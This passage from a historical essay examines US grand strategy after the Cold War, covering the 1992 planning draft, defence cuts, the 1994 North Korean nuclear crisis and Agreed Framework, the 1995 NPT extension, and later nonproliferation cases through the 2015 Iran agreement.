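Brands argues, with good evidence, that the draft stated openly what the administration already believed. In January 1992, a month before the draft circulated, the Joint Chiefs had called in a paper for forces able to stop any potential adversary from competing militarily. Bush wrote to his staff in March that the United States must remain "the active leader of the entire world". The White House returned the revised version with only minor edits. Scowcroft later called the draft arrogant, but Brands finds no sign that his staff objected to its ideas at the time. The State Department complained mostly about the draft's language and its effect on relations with countries such as India.

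Critics then and since have read the draft as a plan for world domination. One historian called the result a programme for a "Second American Empire", and others have traced a line from it to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Brands's documents show that the ambition was widely shared in the government, but that does not refute the critics, since a widely shared ambition can still be an ambition to dominate. The two sides disagree about whether American primacy is domination when most other states are content with it. The passages about Europe and India count against the administration on this question, because both describe limits that Washington wanted to place on friendly countries for its own benefit.

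A more mundane explanation was that the military needed to justify its spending. Tyler (1992), in *Lone Superpower Plan*, saw a military establishment under pressure to find a mission, and Clinton's campaign aide George Stephanopoulos called the exercise "an excuse for big budgets". This fits the timing, since Congress was demanding cuts and planners needed an enemy to size their forces against. But it does not explain why Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, who had no troops to protect from cuts, held similar views. Some scholars, including Ionut Popescu, think the document has received more attention than it deserves, and nobody has shown that a particular decision depended on it.

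### How far Clinton followed it

Clinton had campaigned for deeper defence cuts and a more modest role abroad, but in office he kept most of the strategy. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, said in September 1993 that America was the dominant power of the era and should act with others or alone, depending on which served its interests. The Pentagon kept enough forces to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, partly in case a future adversary proved stronger than expected. When China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1996, Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, and his defence secretary, William Perry, said Beijing should remember that the United States was the strongest military power in the western Pacific. Brands counts NATO's enlargement as part of the same pattern.

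Similar conduct doesn't prove that Clinton's officials were following Cheney's plan. They faced the same world with the same armed forces and allies, and might have arrived at the same policy by themselves. Clinton also departed from any simple version of the plan by expanding trade with China, the country most likely to become a rival, and supporting its entry into the World Trade Organization, which it joined in 2001. A government whose main aim was to prevent a new rival would be unlikely to have helped China grow rich. Clinton's policy is consistent with the more generous reading of the draft, in which prosperity gives states a reason not to challenge the existing order. But the drafters had made that argument about Japan and Western Europe, and they described Asia's communist states as having values at odds with America's.

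### The Base Force and the Bottom-Up Review

The cuts began before the guidance. In 1989 and 1990 Powell designed the "Base Force", a plan to reduce active forces by 25 per cent from their 1990 level. He meant the name to suggest the minimum the United States needed to remain a superpower. Bush announced the plan on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources* (Larson, Orletsky and Leuschner, 2001) describes it as a response to both a shrinking threat and a growing budget deficit. Powell's planners had expected to trim long-term budgets by only 10 per cent. Two months after the announcement, a budget deal with Congress forced a cut of 25 per cent, and most of the extra savings came from spending less on new weapons.

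Clinton's first defence secretary, Les Aspin, cut further in the Bottom-Up Review of 1993, which reduced the forces by about a third from their 1990 level. Aspin first proposed a plan to win one regional war while holding the enemy in a second, and then to win the second. Congress and allies objected, so he adopted the standard of winning both wars at once but left the planned forces much the same. He promised to save $104 billion compared with Bush's plans, but the government saved about $15 billion.

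According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had 34 fighter wings before the cuts, 26 under the Base Force and 20 under the Bottom-Up Review. Active-duty personnel across all the services fell from about 2.1 million in 1990 to 1.4 million at the end of the decade.

### How the lead grew as the forces shrank

The United States cut its forces during the 1990s but still gained military strength relative to Moscow, whose forces shrank faster. Between 1990 and 1999, American forces fell to two-thirds of their former size, while Moscow's fell to a quarter, from about 4 million people under arms in the Soviet Union to about 1 million in Russia. The United States went from having roughly one soldier for every two Soviet ones to having 1.4 for every Russian one, an improvement by a factor of about 2.7. These figures understate the change because they leave out the decay of Russian training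 and equipment.

After inflation, American military spending fell by about a quarter between 1990 and the late 1990s. It fell more steeply as a share of GDP, from a little over 5 per cent to about 3 per cent, because the economy grew by about a third in that time. Troop numbers also fell by more than a quarter, so the United States spent more on each soldier by the end of the decade. Most other countries cut their budgets faster. Brands puts the American share of world military spending in the late 1990s at 35 to 40 per cent.

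Part of the saving came from putting off spending that would be needed later. The Pentagon bought few new weapons and relied on the large stock it had built up to fight the Soviet Union. Cheney argued that Soviet modernisation, which had driven American purchases, had slowed sharply, so the country could put research first and delay production. Larson and colleagues found that money for new equipment still kept being diverted to day-to-day operations. With no competitor modernising quickly, the United States could neglect its equipment for years without losing its lead.

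### Tactical nuclear weapons

Bush also cut nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow had raised doubts about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, he announced that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. He also withdrew tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for use in battle, from American ships. According to Vesser's draft, he took the bomber force off alert and lowered the readiness of 45 per cent of intercontinental missile launchers. These measures and the ones that followed in January 1992 are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

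Mikhail Gorbachev answered within days with similar promises. Cheney credited the initiatives with prompting these Soviet steps and opening the way to START II. That treaty, signed in January 1993, would have left the United States with about half the strategic warheads it had planned to keep, but it never took effect.

Of the reductions made in these years, the initiatives came closest to voluntary restraint, because Bush moved first and no agreement compelled him. But the weapons had lost most of their purpose. The army had kept nuclear shells and short-range missiles in Europe to stop a Soviet invasion from East Germany, which no longer existed. Bush also left American nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. In return for his cuts, he got reductions in a Soviet stockpile that worried him far more. It was a good bargain and a quick one. Neither side stopped to negotiate inspections, so neither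 could check that the other had kept its word.

### What the peace dividend paid for

Americans called the expected savings the "peace dividend". In the 1992 campaign Clinton proposed to cut military spending by a third in five years, and Jerry Brown, a rival for the Democratic nomination, by half. Much of the money went to reducing the federal deficit. Between 1992 and 2000 the budget moved from a deficit of more than 4 per cent of GDP to a surplus of more than 2 per cent, an improvement of nearly 7 points. Military spending fell by a little under 2 points of GDP, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the improvement. Tax revenue from a booming economy accounted for much of the rest. The dividend cannot be traced exactly, because governments do not record what each saving pays for.

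The cuts are weak evidence of restraint towards other countries. Bush's officials wanted larger forces than they got, but they were limited by Congress and the deficit, which had little to do with the wishes of foreign governments. They also did not think they were giving up primacy. Cheney argued that maintaining the American position would cost much less than winning it had cost, or than winning it back would cost. Without the Soviet rival, Americans were less willing to pay for military power but also needed to spend less to stay ahead.

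Operations did not decrease as the forces shrank. The Base Force's planners had not expected much peacekeeping, and Aspin's planners treated it as a minor duty that an army built for large wars could also handle. Larson and colleagues report that these missions were frequent, large and long between 1993 and 1998, and by some estimates occupied as many troops as a major war would. By the autumn of 1998 the service chiefs were warning of serious readiness problems.

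The defence cuts began to reverse before the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the reversal is usually dated to them. As the budget moved into surplus, the government added $112 billion to its defence plans, starting in the 2000 financial year. The increases became much larger after the attacks, and by 2006 military spending was back to about 4 per cent of GDP. Active-duty numbers stayed close to 1.4 million, so the additional money went into fighting wars, pay and equipment.

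## The 1994 North Korean crisis and the choice of a deal over a strike

The Pentagon sized its forces partly for a war with North Korea, and in June 1994 the United States came close to fighting one. The dispute was over a small nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. Clinton's officials had a plan to bomb the reactor and were confident that the strike would destroy it. They settled instead for a deal that froze the reactor for eight years and then collapsed. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

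### What the reactor produced

A running reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb only after a chemical plant separates it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher 2019), a history by a retired CIA analyst, notes that the Yongbyon reactor closely resembled Britain's Calder Hall, which made both electricity and plutonium for weapons. Yongbyon's fuel corrodes in water, so North Korea would eventually have had to reprocess it even if it wanted only electricity. The reprocessing plant therefore did not prove that North Korea wanted a bomb.

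By 1994 the fuel in the reactor contained enough plutonium for four or five bombs, according to Froscher, or five or six, according to the Pentagon. North Korea was also building two larger reactors. In *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, a 1997 article critical of American policy, Sigal wrote that the enlarged complex could produce up to 30 bombs a year.

The fuel rods were also evidence of how the reactor had been used. In 1985 North Korea had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits all members except five recognised nuclear-weapon states not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992 it finally let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, and declared that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had reprocessed fuel on three occasions, and American intelligence suspected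 that it had hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs. By measuring rods from known positions in the reactor, the agency could work out whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load of fuel. Unloading the rods without tracking their positions would make this impossible, and would leave North Korea a few months from having plutonium for several bombs.

### From the withdrawal notice to the sanctions plan

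George H. W. Bush's administration had tried reassurance first. He withdrew tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, including those in South Korea, and he suspended a large annual military exercise there. The two Koreas then agreed to have no nuclear weapons and no plants for reprocessing plutonium or enriching uranium. According to the National Security Archive (2017), Bush's officials knew that North Korea might be negotiating in bad faith but still thought talks were the best course. Even Cheney, whose department was then planning to prevent new rivals from emerging, rejected force.

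In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two waste sites that might show how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave 90 days' notice that it would leave the NPT. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before the notice expired.

The three parties dealing with Pyongyang over the next year wanted different things. The Clinton administration came to care most about stopping the North from producing more plutonium. The IAEA, which had missed Iraq's weapons programme before the Gulf War, insisted on a full account of the North's past nuclear work. South Korea's president, Kim Young Sam, did not want Washington and Pyongyang to settle matters without him. In November 1993 he surprised Clinton at the White House by insisting that the North send an envoy to Seoul before high-level talks between Washington and Pyongyang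 could resume. An agreement reached that winter broke down in March 1994, partly over this demand and partly because North Korea stopped inspectors from taking samples at the reprocessing plant.

On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had begun unloading the reactor. The CIA expected the job to take three months, but North Korea finished most of it in a few weeks. By early June the IAEA said it could no longer select the rods it needed. Its inspectors could still watch the fuel go into the cooling pond, so they had not lost track of the plutonium in it.

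Clinton sought sanctions from the UN Security Council. China openly opposed them and could veto them, so his officials also talked with Japan and South Korea about gradual sanctions that would not need the Council's approval. On 13 June, North Korea repeated that it would treat UN sanctions as a declaration of war.

### The strike plan and what a war would cost

William Perry, the defence secretary, had a plan to destroy Yongbyon with cruise missiles and F-117s, as he told the Los Angeles Times in *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn't go to war* (2017). His assistant secretary Ashton Carter described the preparations in a 2003 Frontline interview, *Ashton Carter*. Planners worked out where a precision weapon would have to hit each building, and were confident they could bury the plutonium in the wreckage without spreading radiation as the Chernobyl accident had.

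The United States could not prevent North Korea from retaliating against South Korea. General Gary Luck, the American commander there, assured Clinton that his forces could reach the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, in six months, but told him to keep two figures in mind, one million killed and one trillion dollars spent. Luck recalled the conversation at a conference described in *20 years later, commemorating a war averted* (Mosettig, 2014). Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas*, cited in an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews, gives an estimate of 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months. Ashton Carter remembered an estimate of "many, many tens of thousands" of deaths.

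These figures measure different things. Luck estimated the deaths in a war fought all the way to the Chinese border, while Oberdorfer's numbers cover only soldiers and include the wounded. All of them assume a full-scale war. The expected casualties from a strike also depended on how likely North Korea was to respond by starting such a war. Nobody could say how likely that was, though Perry thought some military reaction was quite likely.

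North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, within range of Seoul. It could deter an attack without being able to win a war, because its guns could do terrible damage to the city before American and South Korean forces silenced them. The likely extent of that damage is still disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (2017) gave a range of 30,000 to 300,000 dead in the first days, but the Dupuy Institute's *The CRS Casualty Estimates* (2017) pointed out that these numbers came from press articles, not independent analysis. *Lost Seoul* (2025) quotes headlines that predicted 250,000 casualties in an hour, and asks whether the guns are much less dangerous than they seem. Clinton had to decide without such studies, and even the low estimate of 30,000 dead far exceeded the coalition's losses in the Gulf War.

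North Korea's threat to retaliate was credible even though carrying it out would probably have destroyed its government. Ashton Carter thought the United States could warn Pyongyang that retaliation would have this result and call its bluff. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, was less sure. In the Washington Examiner's *History lesson* (2025), he says the North Koreans might have preferred "the uncertainty of a conflict to the certainty of enormous concessions". Monteiro uses the same reasoning to explain why small states resist a much stronger one.

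North Korea, a poor country with no patron and no tested nuclear weapon, had deterred the United States mainly with conventional artillery. Its possible nuclear bombs mattered less. American intelligence thought in late 1993 that it had probably made one or two, but Luck advised that they would add to the carnage without saving North Korea from defeat.

### Reinforcements and Jimmy Carter's visit

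Perry wanted more troops in South Korea before any sanctions took effect, because good preparation would greatly reduce casualties if the North invaded. But sending them could provoke an invasion. North Korea had seen the United States spend months building up an army in Saudi Arabia before attacking Iraq, and might have decided to strike before a similar buildup was complete.

On 16 June Perry, Luck and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented Clinton with three options for reinforcement. Sigal writes that Clinton decided that day to send substantial forces. Perry recalls in Frontline's *William Perry* that they were still laying out the options when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. Carter had gone there as a private citizen, with Clinton's reluctant consent. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had promised him that he would freeze the nuclear programme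 and let the inspectors stay in return for talks. Carter then announced the offer on CNN and publicly rejected sanctions, and UN support for sanctions collapsed.

According to Perry, he had already set the strike plan aside before Jimmy Carter called, though popular accounts often suggest that the call stopped an air strike. Perry says the administration was willing to risk a war but not to start one. The immediate danger came from the sanctions and the reinforcements.

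Clinton therefore chose a deal mostly because a strike might start a war that officials expected to be catastrophic. They had a workable plan for the strike and wanted what it would achieve. South Korea also objected, since most of the dead would have been its people. Its defence minister told Perry in April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2014). Kim Young Sam said after leaving office that he had talked Clinton out of a strike, but Perry's explanation was the risk of a wider war. The two reasons are hard to separate, because the destruction South Korea feared was a large part of the harm officials expected from a war.

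Kim Young-sam, the South Korean president, did not want a settlement that was too generous to the North either. By August, American intelligence analysts were reporting that he hoped to slow the improvement in relations between Washington and Pyongyang. He also faced criticism at home for promising to pay for new reactors in the North without winning firm concessions.

### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994) gives the full text. Its main terms, and what became of them, were these:

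| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant within a month, under IAEA monitoring | It kept the freeze until December 2002 |
| Both sides find a way to store the spent fuel safely and dispose of it without reprocessing in North Korea | The fuel stayed in storage at Yongbyon until North Korea reprocessed it in 2003 |
| The United States arranges two light-water reactors, less useful for making bombs, by a target date of 2003 | The project ran years late, and nobody finished the reactors |
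| The United States arranges 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor is ready | Deliveries continued, with frequent trouble over money, until December 2002 |
| Both sides reduce trade barriers, open liaison offices and later exchange ambassadors | Washington eased some restrictions, but neither side opened an office |
| North Korea accounts fully for its past plutonium before key reactor parts arrive | The project never reached that stage |
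| North Korea dismantles its old reactors when the new ones are complete | The project never reached that stage |

Washington also promised a formal assurance that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. North Korea promised to remain in the NPT and to take steps to carry out its earlier agreement with the South, which banned enrichment.

The order of the steps protected each side from the other. North Korea kept its fuel and buildings while it waited for new reactors, and the United States could withhold their crucial parts until the inspectors were satisfied. But many of the American promises depended on people who had not signed the agreement. Clinton pledged "the full powers of my office" in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994). The Framework was not a treaty, so the Senate had never voted on it. Two weeks later Republicans won control of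 Congress, and they refused to fund the American obligations. Perry took the money for the first oil from a Pentagon emergency fund, and he recalled that the State Department gave up on full diplomatic relations because Congress would never have agreed.

In 1994 the American president could not make a credible commitment even to a modest programme of oil and diplomacy, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a dominant state can reassure weaker ones with promises. Gallucci also said that Americans had accepted an imperfect deal partly because they expected the North Korean government to collapse soon, which gave them less reason to worry about promises that would not have to be kept for years.

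### How the deal collapsed

In 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, and opponents of the Framework in Washington and Tokyo called for ending it. Perry, by then out of office, led a review and offered Pyongyang better relations in return for giving up its missiles and nuclear weapons. By late 2000 a wider deal seemed close, though the two sides had not agreed on how to verify it. Clinton's term ended before they could finish it, and George W. Bush declined to resume the talks where Clinton had left them.

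North Korea had meanwhile been seeking centrifuges, which concentrate the part of natural uranium that can fuel a bomb. This process, called enrichment, could allow it to make nuclear weapons without the frozen reactor. When the American envoy James Kelly raised the matter in Pyongyang in October 2002, a senior official gave an ambiguous answer that the Americans took as an admission. The CIA told Congress the next month that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The Framework did not mention enrichment, but it upheld an agreement between North and South Korea that banned enrichment.

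In November the consortium supplying the oil announced that it would stop deliveries. North Korea said on 12 December that it would restart Yongbyon, removed the IAEA's seals ten days later, and announced its final withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. By the end of June it had reprocessed the fuel from 1994. It exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

### What the freeze prevented

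Under the freeze, North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. The small reactor had taken about eight years to make the plutonium in the 1994 fuel, so another eight years of running would have produced roughly as much again. That suggests about ten bombs by 2003 from this reactor alone. Ashton Carter thought the total would have been "several tens", which assumes that North Korea would have finished the larger reactors. It never finished them, so part of the freeze's effect lasted.

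The freeze delayed a North Korean nuclear arsenal but did not prevent it. North Korea has tested six nuclear devices. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

### Whether a strike would have been better

Ashton Carter said in 2003 that the risk of a strike had been worth running. In 1994 nearly all of North Korea's known plutonium was in above-ground buildings at a single site, and the country had at most one or two bombs to respond with. War has since become far more dangerous. 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017) estimated that nuclear attacks on the two cities could kill between 400,000 and 2 million people, so North Korea could now cause deaths on the scale Luck had feared without sending its army south.

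Gallucci said that a strike would have been meant to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to the negotiations, and that nobody expected it to end the nuclear programme. Bombing Yongbyon would not have destroyed any plutonium hidden elsewhere or prevented a later attempt to enrich uranium in secret. A strike also risked an immediate war, whereas no nuclear war has happened in Korea in the three decades since.

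The deal also kept a strike possible. The fuel stayed at Yongbyon under inspection for eight years, and an American president could have bombed it at any time. The option weakened only when North Korea began to reprocess the fuel in 2003, because it could move separated plutonium anywhere in the country. Perry and Ashton Carter had warned of this that January in The New York Times article *The Crisis Last Time*. Accepting the freeze was the better choice given what officials knew in 1994.

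### Whether Washington gave up a working deal

The decisions of 2002 are harder to defend. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, argued in *Hinge Points* that the Bush administration walked away from the Framework without weighing the technical risks. Plutonium was the urgent danger because Ashton Carter thought the stored fuel could yield five or six bombs within weeks, while enrichment was much further from producing any. Perry also believed that, until the oil shipments stopped, the two sides could still have kept the deal going.

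Critics reply that North Korea was already cheating. Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, compared the arrangement to extortion in Frontline's *Perle*. Froscher blames the collapse above all on North Korea's continued belligerence, and cites a 1999 analysis that already described the Framework as nearly a dead letter. Later events also weakened Sigal's 1997 conclusion that "cooperation worked where coercion failed," since North Korea was soon trying to buy centrifuges. The original deal also followed threats of sanctions and military reinforcements, so it did not test cooperation alone.

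North Korea's conduct justified confronting it, and perhaps demanding a stricter agreement, but not stopping the oil shipments without a plan to keep the spent reactor fuel under guard. The Bush administration, which was preparing a preventive war against Iraq, neither restored the deal nor used force at Yongbyon, and North Korea got the plutonium that Clinton had risked a war to deny it.

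## Nuclear rules and their uneven enforcement, from 1995 to Iran

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which North Korea had threatened to leave, came up for renewal in April 1995, six months after North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. The treaty had entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and its members met in New York to decide its future. Washington wanted the treaty made permanent, and the members agreed. But Washington still decided case by case how hard to try to keep a country from getting the bomb, and it treated India, Pakistan, Libya and Iran very differently.

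### The bargain and its time limit

The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else acquire the weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members agreed to forgo the weapons and accept inspections, and in return got a right to civilian nuclear technology.

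In the 1960s Italy and West Germany, among others, were unwilling to accept these unequal terms forever, so the negotiators put off deciding how long the treaty should last. After 25 years, a majority of members could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). Diplomats who had negotiated the extension recalled in *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) that the United States wanted permanence mainly because it feared that unfriendly states such as Iraq and Iran would seek the bomb. Many developing countries were disappointed that the five nuclear-weapon states had done so little to disarm. A permanent treaty would let the five keep their weapons without ever again needing other members' consent.

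### How the extension passed without a vote

In a Wilson Center interview, the American official Robert Einhorn recalled that the secretary of state sent instructions on the extension to every US ambassador. The treaty required a majority of all members, so absences could defeat the plan, and barely half the members had come to a preparatory meeting in September 1994. A week before the conference, *The NPT Extension Conference* (1995), an American intelligence report from the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, counted about 92 supporters, just over half the members, and warned that success was "by no means assured".

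The Western countries and Russia therefore collected signatures, and on 5 May Canada presented a draft with 104 signatures, enough to win any vote. Some of the lobbying was crude. The White House contacted the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela, whose delegates were promoting other plans. Mexico's delegate went quiet, and Venezuela removed its delegate. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) lists Venezuela among the later sponsors of the Canadian draft.

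South Africa probably did more than this pressure to win over doubters. It had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, and developing countries greatly respected Nelson Mandela's new government. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported permanent extension but proposed a set of principles for judging progress on disarmament. After that, the Non-Aligned Movement, the main grouping of developing countries, could not unite against extension.

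Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, the conference president, wanted to avoid a vote that would show how many members objected. His draft stated that the treaty would continue indefinitely because a majority supported this, so opponents had only to accept that they were outnumbered. Fourteen states, including Iran and North Korea, had sponsored a rival draft but did not pursue it, and the conference adopted Dhanapala's text on 11 May 1995.

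### What the nuclear powers gave in return

The principles that came with the extension called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996, talks on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, and steady cuts in nuclear arsenals. The five also gave security assurances, which are statements that a state will respect or protect another's security and may or may not be legally binding. Six days before the conference opened, the Security Council took note of declarations by the five that they would not use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none, though most of the declarations had exceptions. Onderco and Nuti report that Washington would have considered legally binding assurances, but no one forced it to offer them.

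Egypt bargained harder. According to a Washington Institute analysis from that spring, it had refused to support permanent extension unless Israel, which has nuclear weapons but does not admit it, joined the treaty. American officials bypassed the Egyptian delegation and appealed to President Hosni Mubarak, without success. Egypt then threatened to force the vote everyone was trying to avoid, and it got a resolution endorsing a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Egypt would not sponsor the resolution because it did not name Israel, so the United States, Britain and Russia did. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arab states still describe the resolution as the reason they agreed to the extension.

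Onderco sees these as significant concessions that changed the treaty. But the nuclear powers made sure that the extension did not depend on them, even listing the three main decisions on separate lines so that none would look like a condition of another. Other states took on a permanent legal duty in exchange for political promises, most of which came to little. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it and it has never taken effect. There is still no treaty on bomb material and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East. In May 2026 a conference to review the NPT failed for the third time in a row, with the United States and Iran at odds over Iran's nuclear programme (Lederer 2026, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*). Ikenberry expected a dominant state to win consent by binding itself, but in 1995 the United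 States won it mostly with promises that it could later ignore.

### Ukraine's warheads and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, though Moscow kept the launch codes. Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* describes how the United States joined the talks on removing the weapons after Ukraine and Russia seemed to reach a dead end in September 1993. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for security assurances, payment for the uranium in the warheads, and American help in dismantling its missiles and bombers.

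The United States, Britain and Russia gave the assurances in a memorandum signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and to consult if a dispute arose about these commitments. None of them promised to defend it. Ukraine had asked for guarantees, as Euromaidan Press (2014) notes, but American officials took a guarantee to mean a duty to fight, like the one the United States owed its NATO allies.

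Russia broke the memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. *Could a Breached 1994 Accord Provide Diplomatic Cover for Ukraine Talks?* (Downes, 2022) points out that Russia never formally repudiated it. *Budapest Memorandum Myths*, published by CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, argues that the United States and Britain kept their word, since they had never promised to go to war, and that Ukraine could not have maintained its own arsenal. The first point is correct, but the second is harder to prove because Ukraine had missile factories and skilled engineers. Even so, keeping the weapons would have taken years and lost Ukraine Western support when its economy was collapsing.

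Many people now cite the Budapest Memorandum as proof that a country should never give up nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about American primacy, because Russia, the less powerful of the two Cold War superpowers, broke the promise. Russia's nuclear arsenal was also a major reason the United States would not fight for Ukraine.

### The tests of May 1998

India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had never joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. On 11 and 13 May 1998 it announced five more tests. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to Clinton that India faced a nuclear-armed China, which had attacked it in 1962 and since helped Pakistan get the bomb. His Hindu nationalist party had campaigned for nuclear weapons, and the diplomats who met with Onderco and Nuti thought that nationalism at home probably explained the tests better than the NPT's extension did. Clinton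 telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid if Pakistan did not test, but it went ahead on 28 and 30 May.

On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172. It condemned the tests, called on both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons, and urged them to join the NPT, but it imposed no penalties. The penalties came from American law. Under the Glenn Amendment of 1994, the president had to cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit to any new country that tested, and to oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. Congress had made these sanctions automatic so that governments would believe in them. The president had almost no power to waive them, but Congress could change the law, and it began to do so within two months:

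| Date | What Washington did | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1998 | Congress exempted credit for food exports | American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan |
| November 1998 | Clinton used a new power from Congress to waive several economic sanctions for a year | Both countries had paused testing and shown interest in the test ban, and Pakistan was close to default |
| October 1999 | Congress made the waiver power permanent, and Clinton extended relief, mostly to India | Washington wanted better relations with India, while a coup in Pakistan had triggered separate sanctions |
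| September 2001 | George W. Bush lifted the remaining test sanctions on both | He needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and already wanted closer ties with India |

The sanctions lasted a little over three years, and neither country gave up its weapons. The United States had made similar trades before 1991. In the 1980s it kept giving aid to Pakistan, despite strong evidence of a bomb programme, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It cut off the aid in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. In Pakistan's case, the end of the Soviet threat at first made US policy stricter.

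### The exemption for India

In July 2005 George W. Bush agreed with Vajpayee's successor, Manmohan Singh, to open civilian nuclear trade with India. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and continue its pause in testing. The plan needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries founded in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. Several small members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, objected. The group consented on 6 September 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

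Bush's officials argued that inspecting some Indian reactors was better than inspecting almost none, and that American companies would win business. They also wanted a strong, democratic India to balance China. But the principles of 1995, part of the package that made the NPT permanent, had called on suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. The United States led other countries in setting this condition aside, and Kimball and Rydell note that many suppliers ignored it after the American initiative.

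India had broken no treaty, since it had never signed the NPT. Supporters of the exemption considered this an important difference from Iran, which had signed it. But countries that had given up the bomb in return for nuclear trade could now see that India had both. Pakistan asked for the same terms and Washington refused, largely because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. China sold Pakistan more reactors anyway.

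### Libya in 2003 and 2011

Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from Khan's network. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003, and in October the two governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 19 December Gaddafi announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American aircraft soon flew the nuclear equipment to Tennessee. Bush's officials credited the invasion of Iraq. Other officials pointed out that Libya had offered to discuss its weapons years earlier, because it wanted to end the sanctions that followed the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie. Both explanations may be partly right. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

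In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi. As his troops approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. American, British and French forces began the bombing, and NATO then took command. The campaign helped the rebels, who killed him in October, overthrow Gaddafi. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to leave the country defenceless.

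North Korea had already tested two bombs before the 2011 intervention in Libya, so the intervention cannot explain its programme. Gaddafi had never been close to having a bomb, and might well have failed to build one by 2011 even if he had kept trying. The Western governments had promised him better relations but not protection from his own people. They intervened because they feared a massacre, and it is hard to see how letting one happen could have honoured the bargain of 2003. Still, leaders considering a similar offer could see that two of the countries bombing Libya had negotiated its disarmament.

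### Iran from the 2015 agreement to the bombing

Iran belonged to the NPT but had secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an exiled opposition group revealed in 2002. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped work on nuclear weapons in late 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). Iran kept enriching uranium, which it said was for fuel.

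In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to give inspectors wider access. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would now need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. Some of the limits would expire after 10 or 15 years.

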